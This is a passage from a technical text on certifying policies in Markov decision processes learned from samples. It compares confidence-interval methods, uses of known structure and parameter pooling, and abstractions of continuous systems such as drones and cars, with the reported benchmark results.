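If the frequencies stay the same, the value test reaches the required 0.8 after about 1,240 samples, and the engineer can stop there. A preset Hoeffding analysis would need about 1,500.

The value test improves little on separate tests when there are only three successors. It improves more in the earlier example with ten equally likely successors, five of them hazards. With 1,000 samples, nature can raise the total probability of the hazards by 0.18 under separate likelihood-ratio tests and by 0.11 under the value test. Clopper-Pearson intervals allow 0.12, even with the sample size fixed in advance.

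### Dividing the budget among pairs first

In the usual method, the certifier divides δ among the rounds and then divides each round's share among the state-action pairs. This penalises pairs that the runs reach late. If the share halves every round, a pair first sampled in round twenty receives about a millionth of the δ it would have received without rounds, even though the certifier has not looked at any data from it before.

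Kueffner and colleagues instead divide δ among the state-action pairs first, then run a separate confidence sequence for each pair. A pair's sequence advances only when the system takes that action in that state, so a pair reached late still starts with its full share of δ. Because the next state depends only on the current state and action, each pair's samples are independent draws from one distribution, even if the algorithm uses all its past data to choose where to go next.

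The bounds are valid after every sample, so the program no longer needs separate rounds. It can update the values during a run and favour the actions that currently look best. If the number of states is unknown, the certifier can reserve half the budget for the first 1,000 states, a quarter for the next 1,000, and so on.

The sequences also help in the black-box setting. The certifier uses part of the budget to learn the support, sampling a pair until the lower bounds of the successors seen so far add up to more than 1 − p_min. The remaining probability is then less than p_min, which is too little for an undiscovered successor, so the rest of the analysis can proceed as in a grey box.

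### Savings in experiments

Kueffner and colleagues first compared the methods on single distributions with 2, 5, 10 or 50 successors. They drew 100,000 samples from each distribution and measured the width of the bounds on the expected value for 40 random value functions. At 100,000 samples, the value test gave the narrowest bounds in almost all cases. It sometimes even beat Clopper-Pearson intervals that used the whole budget at a single sample size, as in the example with ten successors. Methods with exponentially spaced checks did well at each check, but their bounds stopped tightening between checks.

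They then estimated optimal reachability probabilities in benchmark MDPs with known support. They report 320 combinations of model and method, although their tables list 15 models and 20 methods, which makes 300. They repeated every experiment ten times, with a limit of 120 seconds per run, and averaged the number of samples needed to reach a chosen precision.

A method's score is the number of samples it needed divided by the number the best method needed, averaged geometrically over the models. A score of 1 would mean it was the best on every model. A timeout counts as twice the worst method's result, and all results below 100 samples count as equal.

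| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Value test | 1.3 |
| Likelihood-ratio test for each transition | 1.5 |
| Clopper-Pearson for each pair, checked at every sample | About 2 |
| Clopper-Pearson in rounds, shares like 1/i² | 5.9 |
| Clopper-Pearson in rounds, shares like 1/2ⁱ | 19 |
| Hoeffding in rounds, shares like 1/2ⁱ | 22 |
| Corrected version of the 2019 method | 50 |

The abstract's claim of "50x less samples" corresponds to the last score, which compares the 2019 method with the best method on each model. Compared with the value test alone, the average saving is 50/1.3, or about 38-fold. Part of the saving comes from simple scheduling changes. The 2019 method is statistically similar to Hoeffding in rounds with a halving budget, which scored 22, but its rounds are a thousand times longer and it chooses its samples differently. With Clopper-Pearson intervals, replacing the halving budget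 with shares like 1/i², and the doubling rounds with rounds that grow more gradually, reduced the score from 19 to 5.9. Dividing the budget among pairs first and updating after every sample reduced it to about 2.

The value test saved more samples on a pursuit game with an average of 2.9 successors per action than on a network protocol with 1.2. On the protocol, it needed about 21,000 samples, slightly more than the best separate test, while the 2019 method needed 390,000. On the game, it needed about 317,000, compared with 1.3 million for the likelihood-ratio tests and 10 million for the 2019 method.

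The scores depend on how timeouts are counted. A run that timed out might have needed far more than twice the worst result, so a method with many timeouts may look better than it is. The time limit can also penalise a method that uses few samples but computes slowly. The value test timed out on one model, and without that model its score is 1.1. The required precision was also often coarse. The permitted width ranged from 0.05 to 0.9, and an interval of width 0.9 gives almost no information about a policy. The average saving may therefore differ for certificates that need narrow bounds.

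Kueffner and colleagues recommend the value test when samples are hard to obtain, as they usually are with physical systems. All their methods handle thousands of updates per second, but their implementation of the value test is sometimes numerically unstable, so they round its results in the safe direction. When samples are very easy to obtain, they suggest a variance-based confidence sequence with a closed formula, which scored 1.8.

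## How can known structure reduce the number of samples?

Engineers often know more about an environment than its list of states. For example, a floor plan shows which cells a robot can reach in one step, which makes some estimates unnecessary. On a uniform floor, the wheels slip with the same probability in every cell, so samples from one cell can be used to estimate the slip probability in all the others.

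### Estimates that the graph makes unnecessary

For a reach requirement without a step limit, the support alone determines some values. A state has value 0 if no path leads from it to the target. Under a fixed policy, a state has value 1 if the target remains reachable from every state the run can visit from there. The certifier needs no samples from such states, because any probabilities with the same support give the same value. In a search for the best policy, if one action leads straight to the target, the state has value 1 and its other actions need no samples.

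The probabilities inside an end component don't matter either if the certifier wants the highest probability of reaching the goal that any policy can achieve. Suppose a depot has three bays, x, y and z. From x the robot drives to y or z with unknown probabilities, and from either one it can return to x or leave the depot. It reaches the goal with probability 0.9 if it leaves from y and 0.2 if it leaves from z. The best policy is to return to x from z and leave only from y. The robot eventually gets to y with probability 1, so all three bays have the value 0.9, regardless of how the probability at x is split between y and z. Meggendorfer and colleagues prove this for every end component, so the certifier needs estimates only for the actions that can leave it.

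A fixed policy might not retry like this. Suppose the robot leaves from whichever bay it reaches first, and that bay is y with probability w. The value in x is then 0.9w + 0.2(1 − w), so the certifier has to estimate w. The saving applies to a fixed policy only if the robot is certain to leave through the same state. With a step limit, w matters even for the best policy, because every retry uses up steps.

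If an action has only two possible next states, one interval is enough. The two probabilities sum to 1, so the interval for one determines the interval for the other, and both are right or wrong together. With three next states, subtraction gives a wider interval for the third probability, because if the intervals for the other two have half-width c, the error in the third can be up to 2c.

A certifier can also merge consecutive steps. Suppose the robot has to pass two doors, and at each one it gets through with probability 0.9 and otherwise ends in the hazard. With 1,000 samples of each door, observed frequencies equal to the true probabilities, and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's lower bound is 0.853 per door, which certifies a probability of 0.853², or 0.728, of passing both. The engineer can instead count how often the robot gets through both doors in 1,000 attempts. This requires estimating only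 one probability, and its lower bound is 0.767. The attempts take about 1,900 steps, slightly fewer than the 2,000 separate samples, because the robot reaches the second door only if it passes the first.

Larger parts of a model can be harder to merge. The certifier has to estimate the probability of each exit for every entrance and every combination of actions inside the part. Five states with four actions each have 1,024 combinations. A fixed policy leaves only one, and merging the whole model under that policy amounts to testing the policy directly. Merging can also be less efficient if the part contains loops. If a run typically needs exponentially many steps to reach an exit, one merged sample takes that many steps, while estimating each transition separately can use every step as a sample.

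| Saving | For the best achievable probability | For a fixed policy |
|---|---|---|
| No samples where the value is 0 or 1 | Yes | Yes, using the values under that policy |
| No estimates inside end components | Yes | Only if the robot is certain to leave through one particular state |
| One estimate for two next states | Yes | Yes |
| Merged chains | Yes, with a merged action for each combination | Yes, with a single merged step |

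### What the graph saves in experiments

Dropping one interval frees its share of the confidence budget for the others, but the number of samples needed depends only logarithmically on each interval's share. Dropping a whole state-action pair saves all its samples. The benchmarks of Meggendorfer and colleagues show both effects. The table gives the factor by which each change reduced the number of samples, compared with Hoeffding intervals and an evenly divided budget.

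| Change | Smallest | Average | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| One estimate for two next states | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.09 |
| Merged chains | 1.00 | 1.23 | 2.01 |
| All model knowledge, with a tighter interval | 1.22 | 1.75 | 3.09 |
| The same, for one particular requirement | 1.60 | 90.59 | 1,579 |

The average of 1.75 includes a factor of about 1.29 from replacing Hoeffding's interval with Wilson's corrected one, so the structure accounts for a factor of roughly 1.4. Collapsing end components helped only on the Mars rover model, by a factor of 1.4 to 1.6, because the other models have no end components with more than one state.

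Knowing the requirement helps much more, but the average factor of 91 is misleading because one Pac-Man model with 557 transitions has a factor of 1,579. The median over the 26 model variants is only about 5. On the consensus protocol, knowing the requirement added almost nothing in some variants because every transition affects the answer.

These factors compare the samples needed to make every relevant interval narrow. A second experiment measured the width of the interval for the optimal value. The researchers collected complete runs with random actions, 30 for each transition in the model, and computed this interval with the baseline method at δ = 0.1. They then counted how many of the same runs the improved method needed to match that width.

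| Model | Width to match | Runs, baseline | Runs, improved | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| firewire, with deadline | 0.075 | 56,160 | 24,732 | 2 |
| consensus | 0.338 | 5,520 | 754 | 7 |
| wlan | 0.724 | 79,680 | 5,859 | 14 |
| pacman | 0.172 | 1,560 | 99 | 16 |
| zeroconf | 0.066 | 8,880 | 112 | 79 |
| zeroconf, with deadline | 0.042 | 61,140 | 455 | 134 |

The number of samples fell by a factor of more than ten on six of the nine models. The graph explains only part of this reduction. On wlan it removed no uncertain transitions, and the improvement comes largely from the tighter interval, since most actions in that model have sixteen equally likely next states. The improved counts also come from checking larger and larger portions of the data until the interval was narrow enough. A certifier who decided when to stop sampling that way would need to correct for checking repeatedly.

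### Turning an action into yes-or-no questions

Any action can be rewritten so that every choice has only two outcomes. Suppose an action has next states s₁ to sₖ with probabilities p₁ to pₖ. In the construction of Wienhöft and colleagues, the first question is whether the next state is s₁. If not, the next question is whether it is s₂, and so on. The answer to question i is yes with probability

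pᵢ / (1 − p₁ − … − pᵢ₋₁).

Each question after the first becomes an auxiliary state, so a state with k possible next states requires k − 1 estimates. A recorded transition to s₃ becomes three samples: not s₁, not s₂, and s₃. The conversion adds no information, and it preserves the value of every policy as long as the auxiliary steps don't count as time steps.

In an interval MDP, the order of the questions affects the certificate. Suppose the first question in the running example is whether the robot returns to s0, and the second is whether it reaches the goal or the hazard. If the robot returns to s0, it tries again, so the satisfaction probability depends only on the second question. That question applies to 700 of the 1,000 samples, which are the same complete runs that direct testing counted. Assigning the whole budget to this one probability therefore raises the Clopper-Pearson lower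 bound from 0.818 to 0.829, the same bound as direct testing.

The questions can also form a tree, which helps with the earlier action that had 1,000 equally likely next states, half of them fatal. With 10,000 samples, separate Hoeffding intervals gave a certified survival probability of 0. If the first question is whether the next state is fatal, its interval has a half-width of 0.023, even when all 999 questions share δ = 0.05. The certified survival probability is then 0.477. The engineer has to choose how to group the states before seeing the data.

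Wienhöft and colleagues developed the transformation to improve the sample bounds for safe policy improvement. The standard bound uses L1 balls, whose size depends on 2ᵏ, and without knowledge of the support k can be as large as the number of states. With two next states, 2ᵏ is only 4. The price is a larger number of states, up to |S|²|A|, but this number appears only inside a logarithm. In the sample threshold given earlier,

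ln(2|S||A|2^|S|/δ) becomes ln(8|S|²|A|²/δ).

With the same parameters as before, the transformation lowers the threshold from 100 million to 22 million samples per pair for 100 states, and from 8.9 billion to 34 million for 10,000 states. The gain depends on what the engineer already knows. If they know that every action has at most three next states, putting 2³ into the original formula gives 15 million for 100 states, fewer than the transformation needs. Separate Hoeffding intervals do not have the exponential term.

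A second version of the bound uses the beta distribution and is lower still, but its proof assumes a uniform prior over the unknown probability. In tests on a 25-state grid, this version needed about half as much data as the standard method before its policies began to improve on the old policy. The thresholds in these tests were too low to guarantee a small loss.

### Pooling samples from different states

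A parametric MDP replaces the transition probabilities with expressions in a few unknown parameters, such as a slip probability θ that appears in every cell of a grid. Here each parameter has one true value, which stays the same during sampling and deployment.

If two state-action pairs have the same expressions for their transition probabilities, their samples come from the same distribution and the certifier can add up the counts. Suppose 400 cells share one slip probability, with 1,000 samples from each. If δ = 0.05 is split evenly across the cells, separate Hoeffding intervals have a half-width of 0.070. The pooled interval uses all 400,000 samples and the whole of δ, so its half-width is 0.0021.

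Engelen and colleagues use pooling in safe policy improvement so that the new policy can differ from the old one in more states. They also remove actions before using any data. They compute from the graph the best and worst discounted reward that any probabilities with the given support could produce, and discard actions that these bounds rule out for an optimal policy. Another version needs more computation but can discard more actions. It gives the transition expressions to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical and arithmetic constraints have a solution. They report that their techniques increase data efficiency by multiple orders of magnitude. Discarding actions does not reduce the number of samples needed to certify a fixed policy, because certification never required samples of actions the policy doesn't use.

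### From intervals to parameters and back

Pooling requires identical expressions. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* presents a method for expressions that differ but share parameters. Its example is a Mars rover that receives commands over two unreliable satellite channels. The channels have unknown reliabilities θ₁ and θ₂, and at each position a command arrives with probability v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂, where the engineers know the coefficients v₁ and v₂. The method has three steps:

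1. Pool the samples of identical expressions and compute a confidence interval for each distinct expression, with δ divided among them.
2. Keep every pair (θ₁, θ₂) that satisfies all the intervals at once. These pairs form the confidence region.
3. Find the lowest and highest value of each expression over this region, which gives a new and often narrower interval.

For example, suppose the rover visits three positions:

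| Position | Probability that a command arrives | Samples | Interval from the samples | Interval after projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5θ₁ + 0.5θ₂ | about 100 | 0.55 to 0.85 | 0.68 to 0.72 |
| B | 0.8θ₁ + 0.2θ₂ | about 6,000 | 0.80 to 0.84 | 0.80 to 0.84 |
| C | 0.2θ₁ + 0.8θ₂ | about 6,000 | 0.56 to 0.60 | 0.56 to 0.60 |

Adding the expressions for B and C gives θ₁ + θ₂, so this sum lies between 1.36 and 1.44. The probability at A is half the sum, so it lies between 0.68 and 0.72. It would take about 6,000 samples from A alone to get such a narrow interval, but none are needed from A if B and C are sampled well.

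The guarantee holds with the same confidence after the projection, because whenever all the original intervals are correct, the true parameters satisfy every constraint and therefore lie in the region.

If the expressions are linear, the constraints are too, and standard linear programming finds the new bounds. A command that passes through two relays in turn, with reliabilities θ₁ and θ₂, arrives with probability θ₁θ₂, which is not linear. The method then replaces the product with a new variable z and bounds it with four linear inequalities, called a McCormick envelope. If both reliabilities lie between 0.8 and 1, the envelope at θ₁ = θ₂ = 0.9 allows z between 0.80 and 0.82, while the true product is 0.81. If the reliabilities can be anywhere between 0 and 1, it allows 0.80 to 0.90. The program therefore alternates between narrowing the parameter ranges and tightening the envelopes. The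 envelope always contains the true product, so the certificate remains valid.

### How much freedom nature keeps

In the tightest version of this model, nature must use one parameter value from the region everywhere. This breaks the independence between state-action pairs that robust value iteration relies on, and finding the best robust policy becomes NP-hard in general. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* proposes several larger sets of models that are easier to solve. Each contains the tightest set, so each gives a valid but possibly lower certificate.

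| What nature may choose | Computation |
|---|---|
| One parameter value for the whole model | NP-hard in general |
| A new parameter value from the region for each state-action pair | A linear program for each pair in every update |
| Any value within the projected interval of each expression | Two linear programs per expression, then ordinary robust value iteration |
| Any value within a separate range for each parameter | Two linear programs per parameter, then ordinary robust value iteration |
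| Any value within the pooled intervals, without projection | Ordinary robust value iteration |

Letting the parameter take a different value for each state-action pair lowers the certificate in the same way as in the wind gust example. Projected intervals can lower it further, because they let the probabilities of several next states reach their limits independently. If every action has only two outcomes, projection doesn't lower it further, since each action then has only one free probability.

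Using a separate range for each parameter takes little computation but can give wider intervals than no projection. In the rover example, θ₁ lies between 0.867 and 0.933 and θ₂ between 0.467 and 0.533. If any combination of values in these ranges is allowed, the probability at B lies between 0.787 and 0.853, a wider interval than the samples gave directly. The probability at A lies between 0.667 and 0.733, still a much narrower interval than the original. Intersecting the direct interval for each expression with the one computed from the parameter ranges keeps the tighter bounds in both cases.

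### Results against plain intervals

The researchers added these methods to PRISM and tested them on eighteen models from six families. They simulated 100,000 runs of each model with random actions and used a confidence of 99.9 percent. Each method then bounded the value of the policy that is optimal in the true model. The plain intervals in this comparison already pooled identical expressions.

| Model and quantity | States | Plain intervals | Projected intervals | New parameter value for each pair |
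|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, probability | 5,463 | 0.670 to 0.814 | 0.719 to 0.767 | 0.725 to 0.761 |
| Mars rover, probability | 191,868 | 0 to 0.797 | 0.488 to 0.515 | Over two hours |
| Betting game, expected reward | 13,500 | 14.4 to 65.3 | 25.8 to 28.7 | 25.8 to 28.7 |
| Parallel betting, expected reward | 151,556 | 13 to 110 | Over two hours | Over two hours |

On the rover model, plain intervals certify nothing, while projected intervals certify 0.488 from the same data. The computation took 115 seconds with projected intervals and 92 with plain ones. Projected intervals require a lot of computation when a model has many distinct expressions, such as the 185,209 in the parallel betting model. Separate parameter ranges still worked on that model and gave 25.4 to 31.7, but on an engagement model with 1,994 states they raised the upper bound from 49.3 to 5,422.

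One published result must contain an error. On the middle-sized glider model, plain intervals give a range of 62.3 to 20,001, while projected intervals give 58.8 to 59.1. Projection only removes models, so the second range should lie inside the first, but the two do not overlap. The other results in the table are consistent with the theory.

In another experiment, the program updated the model during sampling and chose actions that looked best under favourable assumptions. Allowing the parameter to take a different value for each pair then gave the strongest guarantees, in some cases with about a tenth of the runs that plain intervals needed.

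### When the assumed structure is wrong

With plain intervals, the assumed support can safely include next states that never occur, but this is no longer safe when the certifier uses the graph to skip samples. Suppose the floor plan shows a door to the goal, but someone has locked it. According to the graph, a robot that keeps trying gets through with probability 1, so the certifier takes no samples at the door, even though the true probability is 0. The certifier can guard against this error by checking that the data contain every transition that such a conclusion depends on.

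Pooling samples can hide a cell that behaves differently from the rest. If 399 cells have a slip probability of 0.1 and one icy cell has 0.5, the pooled frequency is about 0.101 and the interval runs from 0.099 to 0.103. The certified value for a route through the icy cell may then be far too high. Comparing each cell with the pool before merging the counts would reveal the mistake, because the icy cell's 1,000 samples alone would give an interval of 0.43 to 0.57.

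The projection method includes a partial check of this kind. If no parameter value satisfies all the intervals, the confidence region is empty. If the structure is correct, this happens with probability at most δ, so an empty region is strong evidence that the structure is wrong. The researchers then recommend returning to the plain intervals. If those intervals pool samples, they depend on part of the same structure, so separate intervals for each transition are safer.

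An error in the assumed structure can also go unnoticed. Suppose a hill near position A blocks part of the signal, so commands arrive there with probability 0.60 instead of the 0.70 the formula gives. After 100 samples, the interval at A runs from about 0.45 to 0.75, which contains the projected range of 0.68 to 0.72. The region is therefore not empty, and the certifier uses a false lower bound of 0.68. Exposing the contradiction takes roughly 370 samples at A. The check is therefore weakest in rarely visited states, where the assumed structure replaces the most data.

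## How is a continuous system turned into an interval model?

The interval MDPs so far are built by counting transitions out of each state. A drone's position and speed can take infinitely many values, so the data would almost never contain two transitions out of exactly the same state. An abstraction avoids this by dividing the state space into finitely many regions and treating each region as one state of an interval MDP.

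### From points to regions and back

Suppose a robot in a corridor drives one metre forward at each step, and slipping wheels add a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres. The engineer divides the corridor into regions one metre long. The robot lands in the next region with probability 0.988 if it starts in the middle of a region, but only 0.5 if it starts at either end.

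The transition between the two regions therefore has no single true probability. If the samples start at random points in the region, the observed frequency approaches the average, 0.84, which is too high for a robot that keeps arriving near an edge. A valid interval has to contain the probability from every starting point, so it must include every value from 0.5 to 0.988.

If all intervals meet this condition, the transfer argument for finite models still works, because wherever the system is within a region, its true distribution over next regions is one that nature could choose. Nature must be able to choose differently on each visit because each visit may begin at a different point in the region. This freedom is unnecessary in a finite MDP with fixed probabilities.

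The grid covers only a bounded part of the state space, and one extra state, which counts as failure, represents everything outside it. No region may straddle the edge of a goal or hazard, since its points would then have different labels. To run the policy on the real system, the controller measures the state, finds the region that contains it and applies the input the policy assigns to that region. For an LTL formula, the controller also updates the automaton's state.

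An interval's width comes from sampling error and from the size of the region. With 1,000 samples from the middle of the region and 1,000 from one end, Hoeffding's inequality gives bounds of about 0.457 and 1 at 95 percent confidence. With a million samples from each, the bounds are 0.499 and 0.989. Almost all the remaining width is due to the region's size, so more data cannot remove it, but smaller regions reduce it. For example, from the stretch between 0.4 and 0.5 metres, the robot lands in the next metre with a probability between 0.976 and 0.988.

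### Known linear dynamics and unknown noise

A controller that reacts to the exact position can remove the second source altogether. Badings, Abate and colleagues (2022), in *Sampling-based robust control of autonomous systems with non-Gaussian noise*, consider systems of the form

next state = Ax + Bu + q + w,

where x is the state, u the control input and w random noise. The engineer knows the matrices A and B and the constant disturbance q, but not the distribution of w. Each action of the interval MDP stands for a target point d, usually the centre of a region. The controller solves for the input that would bring the system exactly to d without noise, so the next state is d + w from every point of the region. In the corridor, a robot at 0.3 metres drives 1.2 metres and one at 0.9 metres drives 0.6. Both aim at 1.5 and reach the next region with probability 0.988.

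An action is available in a region only if, from every point in that region, some allowed input can drive the system to the action's target. This requires at least as many independent inputs as state variables. Systems with fewer inputs can often meet the condition if the engineer treats several time steps as one.

To estimate the transition probabilities, the program adds each noise sample to d and counts how many of the N results fall in each region. Badings and colleagues turn the counts into intervals with the scenario approach, a theory from optimisation in which every random sample contributes a constraint. It bounds the probability that a new sample would violate the solution, and they set up the problem so that a violation means landing outside the region. If k of the N samples land inside, the ends L and U of the interval solve

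Pr(k or more land inside, if the probability is L) = β/(2N),

Pr(k or fewer land inside, if the probability is U) = β/(2N),

where β is the permitted error probability. These are the Clopper-Pearson equations with β/N in place of β, as Meggendorfer and colleagues proved. In the paper's own example, 34 of 100 samples land in a region and β = 0.01. The scenario interval runs from 0.174 to 0.538, while Clopper-Pearson gives 0.223 to 0.472, about a third narrower. The difference matters less when many intervals share the budget, because β is then already tiny. With 3,200 samples and β = 10⁻⁹, the scenario interval is only about a fifth wider.

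*Data-Driven Yet Formal Policy Synthesis for Stochastic Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Nazeri, Badings and colleagues, 2025) calls the scenario intervals in a longer 2023 version of this work "very loose" and uses Clopper-Pearson intervals instead. It also extends the approach to nonlinear dynamics with additive noise, if the engineer can sample the noise and the noise-free dynamics separately.

The main benchmark of the 2022 paper is a drone in turbulence, with three position and three velocity variables. The drone must reach a goal within 64 steps without hitting an obstacle. The abstraction has 25,515 regions and between 9 and 24 million transitions. With 3,200 noise samples, the interval model's lower bound on the probability of success reached the required 0.75. In 10,000 simulated runs, the controller's success rate stayed above the lower bound at every sample size. A model that treated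 observed frequencies as exact probabilities predicted a much higher success rate than the simulations showed.

The experiments apply β = 0.01 to each interval separately, so the bound of 0.75 does not quite have the 99 percent confidence that this β suggests. The extra division by N partly compensates. With 3,200 samples, each interval is wrong with probability at most 0.000003, so about 16,000 different intervals could all be correct with 95 percent confidence. The model also has more transitions as N grows, apparently because it leaves out regions where no sample has landed, although nothing proves that the drone cannot land there.

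### Parameters that nobody knows exactly

A drone that carries packages may also have an uncertain mass. In *Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2022), Badings, Romao and colleagues consider linear systems whose matrices depend on unknown parameters within known limits and whose noise has an unknown distribution. They assign no probabilities to the parameter values, so their lower bound has to hold for every value within the limits.

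In their example, the mass m lies between 0.75 and 1.25 kilograms. If the drone starts at rest and applies a force of 5 newtons for one second, it moves 5/(2m) metres, or between 2 and 3.33 metres before noise. Each noise sample therefore gives a set of possible next states 1.33 metres long. A sample counts towards the lower bound only if the whole set lies in the target region, because the bound must hold for every mass. It counts towards the upper bound if any part of the set touches the region. If regions are one metre long, the set never fits inside one, so the lower bound is 0 for any number of noise samples. Weighing the drone to narrow the range of possible masses would help more than collecting more data about the wind.

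The abstraction also allows a different mass at every step, although the real mass stays the same during a flight. This keeps the certificate valid but can lower it, as with the gust of wind in the earlier example. If the engineer estimates the limits for the mass from data, that estimate needs its own share of the confidence budget. In their experiments, Badings and colleagues found that controllers designed for the whole parameter range were more robust to deviations from the assumed values.

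### Unknown dynamics with a Lipschitz bound

Without a formula for the dynamics, an engineer can use a sample from one point to infer how the system behaves at neighbouring points only by assuming some regularity. Nazeri, Badings and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, assume a known Lipschitz constant, a number L such that two states at distance r, with the same input and the same noise, have next states at most Lr apart. The data are triples (x, u, x⁺) of a state, an input and the observed next state. The noise is not observed.

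Take a region R, an input u and a sample that starts at x in R. If the run had started elsewhere in R with the same noise, it would have ended within

L · (largest distance from x to a point in R)

of x⁺. The program draws a ball of this radius around x⁺. For each target region, it counts the balls that lie entirely inside and the balls that touch it. The first count gives the Clopper-Pearson lower bound and the second gives the upper bound. Since each ball contains every next state that this noise could have produced from R, the first count can only be too low and the second too high. The interval is therefore valid for all starting points in R at once.

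These balls are often too large to fit in any target region. In the benchmark, a car has to park while avoiding obstacles. Shifting the car's current position shifts its next position by the same amount, so L is at least 1. If the regions are squares of side h, even a ball around a sample from the centre has a diameter of at least 1.41h, which is too large for a target region of the same size, so all the lower bounds are zero. This explains why Nazeri and colleagues obtained no useful certificate from their 144 regions alone. They then divided each starting region into nine smaller cells and kept the target regions unchanged. The balls shrank to a third of their size, many of them fitted, and the certificates became useful. They show the certified values only as heat maps, along with 100 simulated runs.

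The experiment used 200 million samples, or about 1,300 for each combination of cell and input. Its 95 percent confidence has a weakness. The allowed error probability of 5 percent is divided among only the transitions of the final model, at most 10,000, but the program used the same data to choose each cell's input from 121 candidates. Dividing it among the intervals for all the candidates, about 23 million, would make Hoeffding intervals about a quarter wider.

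### Certified and simulated probabilities

*DARSY* (Badings, Gracia and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that implements this method and divides the confidence budget among all the intervals. A region that no sample reached still gets a positive upper bound on its probability, and with hundreds of such regions these bounds can add up to more than 1. The program therefore uses a first batch of samples to select a set of likely next regions, and a second, independent batch to compute the intervals. It merges all regions outside the selected set into the failure state, which needs only one upper bound.

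The table shows certificates with 99.9 percent confidence and success rates in 1,000 simulated runs.

| System | Regions | 1,000 samples per pair | 10,000 | 100,000 | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature control, two variables | 144 | 0.768 | 0.973 | 0.997 | 1.000 |
| Steered car, three variables | 127,500 | 0.356 | 0.918 | 0.991 | 1.000 |
| Mountain car, two variables | 250,500 | 0.055 | 0.770 | 0.974 | 1.000 |

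The mountain car has too little power to climb a hill directly, so it must swing back and forth to gather speed. With three inputs, the certificate of 0.974 took 75 billion samples.

The bound on the failure state explains most of the gap between certified and simulated values. In the temperature model, about 21,300 intervals share β = 0.001. If none of n samples leaves the selected set, the upper bound on leaving it is roughly

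ln(2 · 21,300/0.001)/n,

or 0.0174 for n = 1,000. Nature can use this probability at every step. Over 15 steps, the horizon in the program's own example of a safety requirement, the certificate falls to 0.9826¹⁵, or 0.768, which is exactly the reported value. For the mountain car, a run of about 105 steps would account for the results with 10,000 and 100,000 samples. This part of the gap is pure sampling error, so it shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

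It also means models learned this way are unstable in the sense defined earlier, so a requirement to patrol forever would get a certificate of 0. The program covers requirements that a finite run can satisfy, as well as safety with a step limit.

### When smaller regions are not enough

Dividing the regions more finely does not necessarily remove the other source of width. DARSY's pendulum model divides the state, an angle and a speed, into a grid of 200 by 200 cells. From the published Lipschitz bounds, the box around each sampled next state is 1.4 cells wide and 1.6 cells high. It never fits in a single cell, so every lower bound is zero. Halving the width and height of the cells also halves those of the boxes, so the boxes still do not fit.

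Despite this, the certificate for a version of the pendulum with bounded noise reached 0.992. The cells that a box touches are neighbours, and when cells are small, their values are nearly equal, so nature's free choice among them has little effect.

Widely spread noise is more harmful. Suppose the next state is equally likely to fall in any of 100 cells in a row, and each box is one cell wide, so it almost always touches two cells. Each cell's true probability is 0.01, but its bounds are 0 and 0.02 even without sampling error. These bounds allow all the probability to fall on the worst 50 cells.

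A two-layer interval MDP limits this by adding bounds for blocks of cells. A block of ten cells fully contains 9 percent of the boxes and touches 11 percent, so its probability lies between 0.09 and 0.11. If the worst 50 cells form five blocks, nature can raise their total probability only from 0.50 to 0.55.

In one temperature benchmark with about 1,000 regions, the certificate was 0 with ordinary intervals, even with 100,000 samples per pair, and 0.738 with the two-layer model. For a pendulum with Gaussian noise, the two-layer model raised the certificate from 0.622 to 0.743. On most other benchmarks, the two models' certificates differed by a few percent or less. The two-layer certificate was occasionally slightly lower because the extra block intervals use part of the confidence budget.

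### Where the regularity comes from

Like p_min in the black-box setting, the Lipschitz constant has to come from knowledge of the system, because the dynamics could change abruptly between any two sampled points. Badings and colleagues suggest obtaining it from expert knowledge or a worst-case analysis of a model with unknown parameters. Estimating it from data alone requires further smoothness assumptions. If the assumed constant is too low, the balls may miss possible next states and the certificate can be false, while too high a constant makes the balls larger than necessary and weakens the certificate. A robot that may bump into a wall can lack a finite Lipschitz constant, because a tiny change in position can determine whether it bounces back.

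In 2020 and 2021, Jackson, Laurenti and colleagues instead used Gaussian-process regression to build interval abstractions. It fits a smooth function to the observed transitions and calculates an error bound at every point. Samples from one region also improve the predictions for its neighbours, whereas the methods above estimate each region separately.

This efficiency depends on stronger assumptions. The engineer chooses a kernel, a function that describes how similar the dynamics are at nearby points. The error bounds hold only if the true dynamics belong to the class of functions that the kernel describes, usually with a known limit on their complexity, and the noise also satisfies certain conditions. Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues point out in *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (2026) that valid bounds are hard to obtain when the kernel's settings are unknown.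 A Lipschitz constant is easier to justify on physical grounds, for instance from a limit on acceleration.

### Growth with dimension

With ten cells per variable, a system with two variables has 100 regions, one with four has 10,000 and one with six has a million. Halving the width of the cells multiplies these numbers by 4, 16 and 64 respectively. The six-variable drone had only 25,515 regions because its grid was coarse, averaging about 5.4 cells per variable.

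DARSY's temperature benchmarks show the same growth. They have twelve cells per variable, and the number of actions doubles with each added variable. The last two columns are for 100,000 samples per state-action pair.

| Variables | Regions | State-action pairs | Intervals | Total samples | Time to build the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 144 | 576 | 21,300 | 58 million | 2.4 seconds |
| 3 | 1,728 | 13,824 | 3 million | 1.4 billion | 44 seconds |
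| 4 | 20,736 | 331,776 | 430 million | 33 billion | 23 minutes |

Going from two variables to four lowers the certificate only from 0.997 to 0.995, because the widths of the intervals depend on the number of intervals only through a logarithm. However, adding variables requires more data and memory.

If independent noise acts on each variable, the program can store much less. Nazeri and colleagues bound the distribution of each variable separately and multiply the results, instead of bounding the probability of every combination. With n variables, κ cells for each and |A| actions, the number of stored bounds falls from

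2κ²ⁿ|A| to 2nκⁿ⁺¹|A|.

For κ = 30 and n = 4, this is a reduction by a factor of 6,750. The saving is smaller in practice because programs don't store transitions they have ruled out. For a robot with four variables and 810,000 regions, the factored model needed 3.4 gigabytes of memory instead of 80. The ordinary model was too large for the researchers' computer, but the factored one gave a certified value of 0.868 from 25,000 samples per pair.

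Factoring also tightens the bounds, because a box only has to fit within a cell along one axis at a time. For a steered vehicle with three variables and 1,000 samples per pair, factoring raised the certificate from 0.0009 to 0.268.

The number of regions still grows exponentially, and the robot's certificate took about 180 billion samples. Multiplying the separate probabilities also gives wrong results when the independence assumption fails, for example when the same gust pushes a drone sideways and upwards.

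### Certifying a controller that already exists

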